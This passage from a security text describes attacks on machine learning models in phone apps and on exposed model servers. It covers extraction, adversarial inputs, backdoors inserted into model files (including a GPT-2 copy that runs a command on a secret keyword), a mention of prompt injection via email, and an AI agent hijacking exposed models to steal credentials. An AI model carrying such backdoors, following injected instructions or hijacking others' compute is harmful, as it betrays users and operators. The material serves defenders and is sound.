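An attacker who cannot extract the model from an app can still make the app run it. Ren and colleagues' tool, DeMistify, automates this. Their example is a finance app that lets customers log in with their faces. The app checks a licence, loads its model, passes it the camera image and reads the result. The model runs in a compiled library that is hard to reverse-engineer, but the rest of the app calls it through a small number of functions.

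DeMistify finds those functions by tracing backwards from the library, then works out the order in which to call them and the values they need. It writes a script that calls them inside the real app, with the attacker's picture in place of the camera's. The licence check succeeds because the licence is genuine. DeMistify took about a minute on average to write a script.

The tool worked on 1,250 of the 1,511 apps tested, or 83%. Custom file formats made little difference because the tool never has to read the file, and it succeeded on 940 of the 1,025 apps that used them. It succeeded on only 38 of the 85 apps with encrypted models. The test covered only Android, and Ren and colleagues had already removed apps that crashed or had no recognisable machine learning feature. The tool also cannot handle heavily hardened apps that ordinary tools fail to unpack. The 83% success rate therefore applies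 to apps that were fairly suitable for the method.

The attacker can query the model privately, without fees, rate limits or logs, even though they don't have its weights. Every query attack that works on a cloud model is cheaper here, and the owner cannot detect it.

### Fooling a stolen classifier

A model file from a phone is not quite ready for the gradient attacks that worked on the skin-lesion classifier. Mobile formats leave out the machinery for calculating gradients, and developers usually quantise the weights, which means rounding them to small whole numbers to save space. The hospital's 100-megabyte network would shrink to about 25 megabytes this way. With a step size $s$ and an offset $z$, a weight $w$ becomes

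$$w_q = \mathrm{round}\left(\frac{w}{s} + z\right)$$

and anyone who has the file can reverse this approximately:

$$w \approx s\,(w_q - z)$$

If $s$ is 0.02 and $z$ is 0, a weight of 0.137 is stored as 7 and converted back to 0.14. The file has to contain $s$ and $z$ for the app to work, so quantisation does not stop someone who has the file from recovering the approximate weights.

In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted and attacked the model in SafetyCore, a Google service for Android that Google Messages uses to blur nude pictures and show a warning. They found the model in an unencrypted file, converted it with a free tool and saw no significant difference between the converted and original models. The four outputs were unlabelled, so they fed the model explicit and harmless pictures and watched which values rose above 0.5. They then used projected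 gradient descent to alter pictures so that the model misclassified them.

Ren and colleagues measured how often an attacker could fool an app without having the model file. They used DeMistify to run photographs of faces through an app that judges whether people are smiling, trained an imitation model on the app's answers, and used the imitation's gradients to make misleading pictures. The share of these pictures that fooled the real app rose from 11% with 3,000 training photographs to 42% with 24,000.

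A public starting model can make the attacker's work even easier. Huang and colleagues' survey of attacks on phone models describes a study of 53 Android apps whose models were made by further training a public network. The attackers identified the network, built a similar one and used it to fool 38 of the apps. The hospital's classifier, which began as ResNet-50, would be an obvious target for this attack.

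### Changing the weights

Someone who can read a model file can often alter it too. DeepPayload, an attack that Huang and colleagues describe, adds a branch to the network that detects a trigger, such as a particular mark in the picture. The model gives the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. The attacker then packs the altered model into a copy of the app and persuades people to install it.

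TensorFlow Lite files are supposed to be read-only, but Huang, Zhang and colleagues used the format's published description to rebuild each model in a writable form. They were able to change the weights and reassemble the app for 327 of 403 apps from Google Play, including some that recognise skin cancer or banknotes. They did this to insert watermarks, but an attacker could also use the procedure to sabotage a model.

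Agyemang and colleagues edited 16 bytes, the space of four ordinary weights, in an Apple model that predicts whom a user will interact with. The output flipped for seven of eight test inputs and became a tie for the eighth, and they saw no check that would have caught the edit. They used a jailbroken virtual device, one with Apple's restrictions removed. On an ordinary iPhone, the file is on a sealed part of the disk that apps cannot write to and that the phone verifies at startup.

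### Copying a rival's product

A competitor can also use the stolen model as it is. In Sun and colleagues' extraction study, more than 81% of the apps contained models that an outsider could use directly, because the models took standard inputs such as photographs and ran on common software.

Sometimes the thief can copy a licence instead of extracting the model. Suppliers of face-recognition software often give customers a licence file, which the software checks before decrypting its model. Customers ship this file inside their apps, where anyone can copy it. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different companies' apps using the same licence, and one licence appeared in the apps of 12 companies. Some of these companies may have had a legitimate arrangement, but Sun and colleagues think illegal use is likely. An offline licence from the supplier Face++ cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year and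 put no limit on the number of devices, so the supplier could not easily notice extra users.

Sun and colleagues also estimated that stealing a model could save a competitor $772,040 in development costs. Five engineers' pay for a year makes up $725,000 of that, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how many people the work would really have taken.

### Attacks that need somebody else's phone

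Taking a model from one's own phone is very different from using it against another person, and Huang and colleagues conclude that many published attacks make strong assumptions about the latter. To make a patient's mole-checking app give a wrong result, an attacker would have to control what the patient photographs. To use a backdoor, the attacker would have to get an altered app onto the patient's phone. Android rejects the altered app as an update to the original because its signature is different, but a patient who has never installed the original might still be tricked into installing the altered one.

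Other attacks have technical obstacles. To change a few weights without making the model obviously worse, an attacker must find the right ones among millions. "Sponge" attacks, which poison a model's training so that the model drains the battery, may work on one phone's processor but not on another's.

These objections are convincing for the mole app but much weaker when the attacker supplies the input. A fraudster who applies for a loan in someone else's name holds the phone and controls the camera. Sun and colleagues found more than 100 banking and loan apps that used models on the phone. The sender of a nude picture can alter it before SafetyCore checks it, and a spammer chooses the words of a text message. Developers can reduce the damage by having a server make the final decision, but the app then has to send the server some of the user's data.

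### Encryption and obfuscation

Encrypting the model is still worthwhile, even though the app must eventually decrypt it, because encryption prevents the simplest form of theft with little overhead.

MMGuard, one of the tools in Huang and colleagues' survey, ties a model to a particular app. It scrambles some of the weights so that they work only with a key derived from the app's signature, and it checks the model's hash when the app starts. A stolen model gives poor answers, and an altered one does not run. The checks added an average of 449 milliseconds to the start-up time, and the tool worked on 37 of 43 apps. However, the checking code is also in the app, where an attacker can study it, change it or watch it run.

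Obfuscation leaves the model working but makes it hard to understand. ModelObfuscator renames the parts of a network, hides their settings and adds layers and connections that do nothing useful. It barely slowed the models down, but it used about 20% more memory and made apps 3 to 60 megabytes larger. Its developers later showed that an attacker could bypass it by watching the app run. Their replacement, DynaMO, disguises the weights so that the correct result appears only when paired operations run together. It reduced the share of extractable weights from 98.8% to 52.5%, but used 28% more memory.

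An obfuscated model still has to give the right answers, so the real calculation must happen somewhere in the phone's memory. Obfuscation also does not affect an attacker who uses the app's own functions. Ren and colleagues' tool worked on 88% of apps with obfuscated code and 76% of apps without it.

### Running the model in TrustZone

Hardware can prevent the phone's owner from reading the decrypted weights. TrustZone, the trusted execution environment in Arm processors, divides a phone into an ordinary world, which runs Android and its apps, and a secure world, which runs its own small operating system. Programs in the ordinary world cannot read the secure world's memory, even if the owner has full control of Android.

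The secure world was designed for small jobs such as handling keys, but models are large. More than half of the apps in Sun and colleagues' study used the graphics processor to speed up their models, which programs in the secure world usually cannot do easily. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) worked out the overheads for Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on a small development board. Stored at one byte per weight, the model needs 8 gigabytes of memory, and phones on sale have at most 24.

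Reserving 8 gigabytes permanently would leave too little memory for other apps. Loading the model only when someone asks a question delays the start of the answer by 11.6 seconds. Of that, starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing the continuous stretch of memory that TrustZone requires takes up to 4.2, and decryption takes 0.9. Most of the rest is spent reading the file from storage. The main processor then takes 164 seconds to read a 512-token prompt. The board's neural processor, a chip for this kind of arithmetic, is 12.5 times as fast at this step, but it is normally assigned to the ordinary world.

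TZ-LLM reduces the wait by overlapping these steps. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the system can run the first layers while it loads and decrypts later ones. If memory is free between questions, it keeps the first layers loaded. To share the neural processor, it leaves scheduling and power management to the ordinary driver. This adds only about 1,000 lines of code to the secure world, compared with more than 60,000 for a full driver, which leaves fewer places for a dangerous mistake.

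TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer on average than an unprotected system to produce the first token, depending on the model and task, and generated later tokens 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. Both systems loaded the model's weights on demand, so these figures exclude any slowdown from doing so. The design does not protect against someone who attaches equipment to the memory chips, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. It also does not address side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use.

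For most developers, availability is a bigger obstacle than speed. Huang and colleagues note that phones still lack a widely adopted way to run ordinary models in a TEE without special work for each combination of model, software and processor. The hospital therefore could not turn on TrustZone protection for its mole app without this work.

### Splitting the model in two

A cheaper approach keeps only part of the work in the secure world. Most of the computing in a language model consists of multiplying an input $X$ by tables of weights $W$. The secure world can disguise the weights, let the fast ordinary processor do the multiplication and then remove the disguise from the result. If the disguise is multiplication by a table $T$, the ordinary world sees only $\tilde{W} = WT$, and the secure world recovers the right answer from

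$$XW = (X\tilde{W})\,T^{-1}$$

This saves time only if undoing $T$ is much easier than the original multiplication, so designers have used simple disguises, such as reordering the columns of $W$ and multiplying each by a secret number. Other designs add a mask to the weights. A completely random mask would hide them well, but subtracting its effect would take the secure world as long as doing the whole calculation itself. Practical masks therefore change only a few weights or follow a simple pattern.

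*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a weakness that several of these schemes share. Many private models are slightly adjusted versions of public ones, so an attacker can compare the private model's disguised columns with the public model's columns.

Suppose a public model has the columns (3, 4) and (5, 0), and a company's further training turns them into (3.1, 4.0) and (5.0, 0.2). The secure world swaps the columns and multiplies them by 2 and 3, so the attacker sees (10.0, 0.4) and (9.3, 12.0). The first is almost horizontal, like (5, 0), and the second slopes upwards, like (3, 4), which reveals the swap. Comparing their lengths with the public columns gives multipliers of about 2.00 and 3.04. Dividing by these gives the attacker a good approximation of the private weights, including much of what the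 company's training changed.

The simple masks give too little protection because they leave most of this directional information intact. The full attack combines observations from several rounds of disguise, then corrects the remaining errors by training on a small set of the model's answers. It produced close copies of models protected by published schemes, including ArrowCloak, which was designed to stop an earlier attack based on directions.

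Zhou, Li and colleagues propose stronger disguises that mix columns together and disturb the rows as well. On average, these reduced the accuracy of the attacker's copy to about what an attacker could achieve by querying the model alone. But they tested the disguises only against their existing attack, and do not claim they would withstand one designed to defeat them. Because earlier schemes were broken so quickly, a company with a valuable model should not rely on the new ones yet. The attack depends on a known public starting point, so a company that trained its model from scratch would be less exposed.

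### Watermarks

A watermark can help an owner prove that a model was stolen, though it cannot prevent the theft. The owner adds a backdoor that makes the model give a prearranged answer when a picture contains a secret mark, such as a small square in one corner. If a rival's app gives the same answer to pictures with that mark, the app probably contains a copy of the model.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed THEMIS for app stores, which could add watermarks for developers who lack the expertise. In their tests, watermarked models gave the prearranged answer more than 80% of the time. Watermarking also reduced accuracy by up to 12.76% when THEMIS had no list of the model's labels. A loss that large would be unacceptable in an app for detecting melanoma. A thief may be able to disrupt the watermark by converting the model to another format or having the app alter the model's outputs. The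 owner also has to suspect a particular app before testing it for the watermark.

### Models that come with the phone

Apps increasingly use models that Apple or Google has already installed. According to *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026), Google's AICore, introduced with Android 14, lets many apps share the language model Gemini Nano. AICore restricts access with an approved list and runs in an isolated part of Android. An app that uses such a model contains no weights of its own for an attacker to steal, and someone who repackages the app cannot change the shared model. However, the developer depends on Apple or Google to fix the model's mistakes.

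The installed models are not necessarily secret. Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 model files from Apple devices and Apple's downloadable system software, and found readable weights in 368. The test for readable weights was lenient, and some files passed only because the sampled values were all identical. Many files were the same on iPhones, iPads and Apple TVs, so an attack that works on one product may work on the others.

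They also tested Apple's filter for unwanted text messages by inserting invisible characters. This changed the filter's classification in 13 of 20 tests of the Indian-English version and 14 of 20 of the US-English version. They had to use a substitute for the part of the filter that splits text into tokens, so the rate on a real iPhone may differ. The filters also labelled eight or nine out of ten unaltered handwritten phishing messages as "transactional", the category for messages such as delivery notices.

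The researchers told Apple about a model that crashed when loaded and two leaks of internal information. Apple reproduced the crash but said that none of the three crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agreed that the crash did not. They did not report the altered weights or the phishing results, so Apple's response did not cover them.

System models also make the privacy gain harder to judge. The mole classifier processes one photograph. An assistant built into the phone may combine calendar entries, emails and drafts to answer a question about a meeting, then store what it infers and include it in a message to someone else. Chung and Badhe (2026) point out in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that local inference determines where the computing happens, but not what the assistant may read, how long it keeps its conclusions or when it sends a request to the cloud. An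 email could also contain hidden instructions that the assistant follows, known as prompt injection.

Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, used public documentation to rate four systems, including Gemini Nano and Apple's local models, on a scale from 0 to 3. All four reached level 1 for limiting the data they use and for separating information from different parts of a person's life. The researchers did not test the systems, so the scores reflect only what the companies have documented.

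### When the weights are public anyway

Some developers have no secret weights to protect because the model they ship is already public. Google's Gemma 4 family, for example, includes two versions meant for phones, E2B and E4B, which anyone can download. Encrypting an unchanged copy or running it in TrustZone would not keep its weights secret. If a developer has trained the model further on private data, the new weights may be secret, but attackers can still download the original and use it as the starting point that Zhou, Li and colleagues' method needs.

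Publishing a model's weights does not make it safe for others to change them. A patient needs to know that the model in the app is the one the hospital tested, and the hospital can help by putting the model's hash in the signed app and having the app check it at each start. Attackers have white-box access to an open model from the first day, so the hospital should test it against gradient attacks before releasing it.

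Research offers less help with misleading inputs than with theft. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers on models that run on phones and other small devices. Half of the defence papers and about a quarter of the attack papers concerned theft. Roughly a third of the attack papers concerned misleading inputs, but the review found no defence paper that dealt with them. General methods such as adversarial training still apply, but the developer has to use them before the model goes onto the phone.

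## Exposed model servers and stolen keys, from 2018

Putting the classifier in a phone app gives every patient a copy of it. The hospital can avoid that by running the classifier on its own servers, and containers made this much easier. To set up a model server by hand, a developer has to install a graphics driver, a machine learning library, an inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests to it) and dozens of smaller packages, all in versions that work together. A container image holds everything except the driver, already matched, so one developer can have a working server in minutes. Kubeflow, first released in 2018, offered a complete machine learning system for Kubernetes, with notebooks for writing code, training jobs and a dashboard to manage them.

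Developers often built such tools without a login because they expected only trusted colleagues on a private network to use them. That would be tolerable behind the hospital's firewall, but a rented cloud machine may have no such firewall, and then anyone on the internet can use the tool as a colleague would.

Packaging software in a container can also undo a safe default. Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, normally accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Inside a container, that address refers to the container, so the packaged version accepts connections from anywhere, and Ollama's example command for Docker makes its port available on all the host's network addresses. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* that Docker routes the traffic past ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, so strangers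 can use the server even when a ufw rule blocks the port.

### Kubeflow dashboards

In April 2020, attackers began installing cryptocurrency miners on Kubernetes clusters through open Kubeflow dashboards. Microsoft saw attacks on "tens" of clusters, according to Cybersecurity Help's *New cryptomining campaign targets ML-focused Kubernetes clusters*. Machine learning clusters suit mining because they have plenty of computing power, sometimes including GPUs.

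By default, Kubeflow's dashboard sits behind a gateway that only internal users can reach. Huawei Cloud warned its customers that changing the gateway's type to "load balancer" puts the dashboard on the internet. The change let users open the dashboard directly, but it also let anyone else open it and start new containers in the cluster. Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020) described how an attacker could start one from a malicious image by using the dashboard's ordinary feature for creating notebook servers.

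The attackers did not need a programming error, so there was nothing to patch. Two days after Microsoft's report, Vasconcelos (2020) told users in *Security breach* to check that the gateway had no public address. The advice was right but did not reach everyone, and a year later Weizman (2021), in *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow*, reported another wave of attacks.

### Ray and the missing login

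Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. It runs any code a user submits as a job, so in versions without a login, anyone who can reach the job interface can run any code on the cluster.

In November 2023 this became CVE-2023-48022, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed the entry. Security Boulevard's *Hundreds of Clusters Attacked Due to Unpatched Flaw in Ray AI Framework* (2024) quotes the company's statement that "Ray's security boundary is outside of the Ray cluster". Anyscale considered the missing login neither a vulnerability nor a bug, and told users to keep untrusted machines away from their clusters. It had considered adding a login but, as TechTarget reported, feared that users would rely on it too much.

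A password would have kept out strangers, who did most of the damage. Anyscale had a point, though, because Ray is meant to run other people's code, and a password would not stop one authorised user's job from interfering with another's. The dispute made the problem harder to notice. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* explains that most tools that scan software for known flaws did not report this one, because its status was disputed. Oligo named the attacks ShadowRay.

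The first wave of attacks ran from September 2023 to March 2024. De Yeager reports in *ShadowRay 2.0* that attackers returned about two years after the flaw became public and built a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, that mined cryptocurrency and spread itself to other clusters. Positive Technologies' *Anyscale · Anyscale Ray · CVE-2023-48022* gives 230,000 as the number of exposed Ray servers. Some accounts attach this figure to the attacks, but it doesn't measure how many servers were hijacked.

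Users of Ray 2.52.0 and later can choose to require a login token, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), a database record last updated in October 2026. The token requirement protects only those who turn it on, and the entry is still marked as disputed.

### Counting open Ollama servers

Ollama's local interface also requires no login, and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports that the maintainers do not plan to add one. LeakIX found 12,269 open servers in February 2026. Other counts range from about 1,100 to more than 300,000, mainly because counting methods differ.

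Cisco found just over 1,100 exposed Ollama servers in 2025 with Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Insecurestack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* repeated the query in April 2026 and got more than 25,000, but attributed part of the increase to Shodan getting better at recognising Ollama. The figure of about 175,000 in SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* includes every host seen over 293 days, however briefly it was online. The largest estimate, over 300,000, came from the security company Cyera in May 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026).

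Many of the apparent servers are also honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to record attacks. In *Ollama Drama*, the internet-scanning company Censys noticed that over 70% of the Amazon-hosted machines in its results offered 49 or more services, while no machine at the German host Hetzner offered more than 26. A real server rarely offers as many as 49. After removing machines with more than 45 services, Censys had about 10,600 left, and only about 1,500 of those answered a prompt.

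In the newest scan, on November 10, 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers. Rapid7 used a different method from the earlier scans, so its count does not show that owners have been closing servers. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* notes Rapid7's warning that such statistics should leave out likely decoys.

Rapid7 also read each server's list of models and found signs on 4,209 servers (54.8%) that strangers had accessed them. Cornelißen lists the main signs, and a server can appear in more than one row.

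| What the model list contained | Servers |
|---|---|
| Marker names, some including the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models loaded from a bare network address | 1,817 |
| Models from free tunnels or throwaway registries | 1,721 |
| "gpt-4o", "gpt-4" and "claude-3-opus" together, probably small models renamed | 1,190 |
| Coded paths to files such as the system's password file | 55 |

An attacker can easily test a server by making it fetch a model from the attacker's address. If the request arrives, the attacker knows that the server accepts commands from strangers and can connect to the outside world. Some markers from June were still there in November, so the servers' owners had apparently not looked at the list for five months. The coded paths show what the attackers wanted, including cloud settings and passwords, but not whether they got it.

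An open server can expose more than its own computing time. About 79% of the servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's paid cloud. If the owner had signed in, a stranger could use the owner's account without exploiting any flaw, though Rapid7 did not test how many owners had signed in. Embedding models, which turn text into numbers for searching, were on 28% of the servers, and Rapid7 suspects that many of these servers were connected to collections of internal documents. Ollama versions before 0.17.1 also have a flaw known as Bleeding Llama. An attacker uploads a model file that gives a false size for its contents, and Ollama reads past the end of the file into whatever else is in memory.

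Ollama is a small part of the problem. In July 2026, Censys counted 267,915 internet-facing systems running AI-related software across 44 products, up 63% from 164,088 nine months earlier (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*). The most common product was n8n, which connects AI models to services such as Slack and Google Drive and stores the passwords for them. Roughly 77,000 of its 113,926 exposed servers ran a version with at least one critical flaw. This does not prove that attackers could exploit all of them (Sabin, 2026, *Companies are building with AI*). Many exposed systems may also have a login, but in a separate survey of 36,769 AI endpoints, only 2% required one at the level of the web connection (Paganini, 2026, *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*).

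### LMDeploy, attacked overnight

CVE-2026-33626 is a flaw in LMDeploy, an open-source inference server. The first reported attack on it came about 12.5 hours after the advisory that announced the flaw, so server owners had very little time to patch.

The flaw was in how LMDeploy loads images for vision models. A user could supply a web address instead of an image, and LMDeploy would fetch whatever was there, even from its own private network. This is called server-side request forgery. The firewall stops an outsider from connecting to the hospital's patient database, but a model server inside the network may be able to connect, and the outsider can use that server to find out which internal machines respond. On a cloud machine, the same attack may reach the internal service that issues temporary credentials.

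Attackers can list exposed model servers before an advisory comes out, then attack them as soon as they have a working exploit. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, LiteLLM and the inference server vLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests, about 1,100 per decoy per day. Roughly three quarters of the requests were for information such as model lists and version numbers, and only about 6% of the visiting addresses were used to try to generate anything with a model. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, which gives it a reason to emphasise the threat, but the speed is plausible given how many people scan the internet.

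### Taking over a gateway

A company that uses several language models often puts a gateway in front of them. The company's programs send requests to the gateway, which adds the right provider's key and forwards them. LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway, supports more than 100 providers. It can also issue "virtual keys", which let each team use the gateway without seeing the providers' real keys.

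Microsoft (2026) investigated an attack on an exposed LiteLLM gateway. It believes that the attackers probably combined two flaws. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands through a feature for testing connections to outside tools. CVE-2026-48710, in a web library that LiteLLM uses, can allow someone to get past the login. Once inside, the attackers worked through several stages:

1. They read the gateway's environment variables, which are settings that a program receives when it starts. These included the providers' keys, the gateway's master key and the address and password of its database.
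2. They downloaded a program, gave it a name resembling an ordinary system service, and ran it.
3. They checked the machine for rival cryptocurrency miners, deleted the rivals' scheduled tasks and prepared to run their own.
4. They used the stolen password to open the database and copied the model settings and virtual keys.
5. They added their own login key to a service account and locked some of their files against deletion, so that they could return and the owner would have trouble removing them.

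An intruder who breaks into the hospital's classifier gets one machine's processors and the photographs that pass through it, and loses both when the hospital shuts the machine down. Breaking into a gateway with keys for three providers gives the intruder access to the most capable models those providers sell, from any computer. The keys keep working until somebody cancels them, even after the hospital has repaired the gateway. The gateway may also handle the text of every request, so one break-in can expose the prompts of every department.

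Microsoft described two related attacks. In RAGFlow, which lets language models search a company's documents, the attackers altered the software to send them every provider key that anyone entered. They would also have received any replacement key entered there. In Kestra, which runs automated workflows, the attackers got past the login and created a workflow that ran their commands. The Kestra container had access to Docker's control socket, which programs use to manage containers, and the attackers used it to read the environment variables of the other containers on the machine.

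In March, a group called TeamPCP had published two malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the site where Python programmers download packages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). The releases stole cloud and AI credentials, so companies that installed every update immediately were more exposed than those that waited. But waiting would have been dangerous when flaws in LiteLLM itself became public. Operators therefore need to treat urgent security fixes differently from routine releases.

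The security company Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and similar services, including credential theft and cryptocurrency mining, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### Keys in apps, and access for resale

A thief may be able to get a provider's key without breaking into any server. Suppose the hospital adds a chatbot to its mole-checking app to explain results, and the developer puts the language model provider's key in the app. Anyone who unpacks the app can find the key. Encrypting the key helps only a little, as it does with models, and the phone's owner can also look for the key in the app's traffic.

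The better design keeps the key on a backend, a server run by the hospital that passes the app's requests to the provider. But if the backend forwards whatever it receives, an outsider can copy its address from the app and use the model without seeing the key. The backend therefore has to check that the caller is a patient with an account, limit how much each patient can use the model, and write the model's instructions itself. If the app sends the instructions, anyone can turn the mole assistant into a free general-purpose chatbot. The database that stores the patients' conversations needs its own access rules.

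Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the theft of paid model access "LLMjacking" in May 2024, when thieves were using stolen cloud credentials. Sysdig writes that an industrialised black market existed by 2025. A buyer sends requests to the reseller's server, which forwards them with a stolen key and can switch to another if the owner cancels the first. Lenhard describes a market that sells access to American models at a steep discount, using both stolen keys and accounts registered in bulk.

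Attackers have also begun to automate the takeovers. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency, leaving the models' operators to pay for the computing used to attack other people.

### The bill from one leaked key

Suppose the hospital's provider charges $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million tokens of output, which was Anthropic's list price for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A patient's question, with the hospital's instructions, takes 2,000 tokens, and the answer takes 500. One exchange then costs

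$$\frac{2{,}000 \times \$5 + 500 \times \$25}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0225$$

If 500 patients each ask one question a day, the hospital pays $11.25 a day. If a reseller finds the key at 6 p.m. on Friday and its customers send 20 similar requests a second, the hospital pays $1,620 an hour, or $38,880 a day. By 8 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, it owes $100,440. Other prices would change the bill in proportion. The daily cost of $38,880 is close to the $46,000 worst case that Sysdig modelled in 2024, though a real provider's rate limits might stop a small customer's account from reaching it.

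A spending cap of $50 a day would be a cheap defence. The reseller would use up the allowance after 2,222 requests, in less than two minutes. The patients would have no chatbot until the hospital replaced the key, but that outage would be much easier to fix than a six-figure bill. A separate key for each service would keep the hospital's other programs running in the meantime.

### Has AI shortened the time to patch?

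The attack on LMDeploy fits a common argument that AI has made slow patching more dangerous. Language models can find flaws and turn a published description of a flaw into a working exploit, so defenders have more to repair and less time to do it. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026), in *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, add that open models make this easier for criminals because they can get round the models' safeguards.

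Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that public catalogues had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and finds that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, the number of exploited flaws has also doubled, from under 700 for 2025 to about 1,400 for 2026.

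The increase is uneven. Nanos and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, counted the flaws recorded each quarter in Nvidia's graphics driver and its CUDA software, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker, which together underlie most rented AI clusters. They did not find the jump they expected. For the Linux kernel, the change was not statistically significant. They found a clear increase in Nvidia's and AMD's wider collections of AI software, and another among companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with AI. They caution that AI software is changing quickly and has many more users, which could explain the additional bugs even if AI did not help find them, and that Glasswing members have a reason to publicise their repairs. They also tried many comparisons, so some would look significant by chance.

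AI may have affected the core software even though they found no rise there. Reviewers are overloaded, and flaws found by AI may appear in the catalogue late or not at all.

None of these figures measures how long attackers take to exploit a published flaw. That would require the time from advisory to first attack for many flaws over several years, and LMDeploy is only one case. Skilled attackers sometimes moved that fast before they had AI to help them. Microsoft noticed that some of the programs in its three cases had the tidy structure and explanatory comments often found in AI-written code, but it drew no conclusion about who or what wrote them. The evidence that AI has produced more flaws to repair is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has shortened the time available to repair each one. Faster patching would not have protected the open Kubeflow dashboards anyway, or an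 Ollama server whose owner had published its port.

### Controls for each case

Most of the controls are old and inexpensive. The table separates those that would have kept the attacker out from those that would have reduced the harm afterwards.

| Case | To keep the attacker out | To reduce the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow | No public address for the dashboard | Allow only approved container images |
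| Ray | Private network; token login from version 2.52.0 | Block outgoing connections to mining services |
| Ollama | Publish the Docker port only at 127.0.0.1; put a login in front of any remote access | Turn off cloud models; limit outgoing connections |
| LMDeploy | Login, and the patch | Block the server from internal addresses it does not need |
| LiteLLM gateway | Private network, and patches for both flaws | Spending limits; restricted database permissions |
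| LiteLLM package | Pin a known good version and test new ones | Short-lived credentials |
| RAGFlow | No public access | Make the program's files read-only |
| Kestra | The patch; no public access | Do not give the container Docker's control socket |
| Key in a phone app | Keep the key on a backend that checks its callers | Daily spending cap |

Microsoft also recommends moving providers' keys from environment variables to a managed secret store. That would have defeated the simple search in the LiteLLM attack, but a gateway has to obtain the keys to use them, so an intruder who controls it can often obtain them too. Restricting outgoing traffic also helps, because stolen keys are useless to an attacker who cannot send them anywhere, but somebody has to update the list of permitted addresses whenever the hospital adds a provider.

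The hospital can check for an open Ollama server in a few seconds. Cornelißen suggests requesting its model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. If a list comes back, even an empty one, the server is open. If nothing comes back, the server may still be reachable through another port or through IPv6, the newer form of internet address. If the list contains models that nobody at the hospital installed, the hospital should do more than delete them. It should disconnect the server, save the logs, use a clean machine to replace every credential the server could read, and rebuild the server from scratch.

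## Platforms that run uploaded models, from the early 2020s

A login and a firewall keep strangers away from a model server, but they do not stop the hospital's own staff from downloading and opening a harmful model file. Some formats contain instructions that the computer carries out while opening the file, so a model file can harm the computer as well as give wrong answers. A harmful model could copy the password to the patient database before anyone had used it to examine a mole.

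This mistake became more dangerous when companies began running models for anyone who uploaded one, because they had to open files from people they had no reason to trust. Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, lets users try uploaded models on its own machines. Replicate runs models that users package in containers, and Google's Vertex AI trains and runs models for business customers.

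### Instructions inside a model file

Pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects, stores a list of steps for rebuilding the object. Some steps put a number or a piece of text in memory, and others name a function and call it. PyTorch, a popular machine learning library, uses pickle to save its models. Loading a normal PyTorch file calls functions that assemble tables of weights, but loading a malicious one can call a function that runs an operating system command.

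The victim may notice nothing, because the file can run its command and then load a working model. The security company Wiz demonstrated this on Hugging Face in 2024 with an altered copy of GPT-2, an old OpenAI language model. The copy answered questions normally but ran a command when the prompt contained a secret keyword.

Safetensors, a newer format, avoids the problem by storing only numbers and a list of where to find them. The first layer of the hospital's ResNet-50, for example, has 64 filters that each cover 7 by 7 pixels in 3 colours. That makes 9,408 weights, which take up 37,632 bytes at four bytes each. The start of a safetensors file gives the layer's name, its dimensions, the type of number and the positions of the first and last bytes. The loading program copies those bytes into a table, and the format has no commands for making it do anything else. The program still has to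 check that the positions are possible, since a false size in a model file caused Ollama's Bleeding Llama flaw.

Other formats fall between these two. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), the table's main source, compares the formats that five popular machine learning libraries recommend.

| Format | What the file contains | Can a malicious file run code? |
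|---|---|---|
| Pickle, loaded without restrictions | Whole model | Yes, by design |
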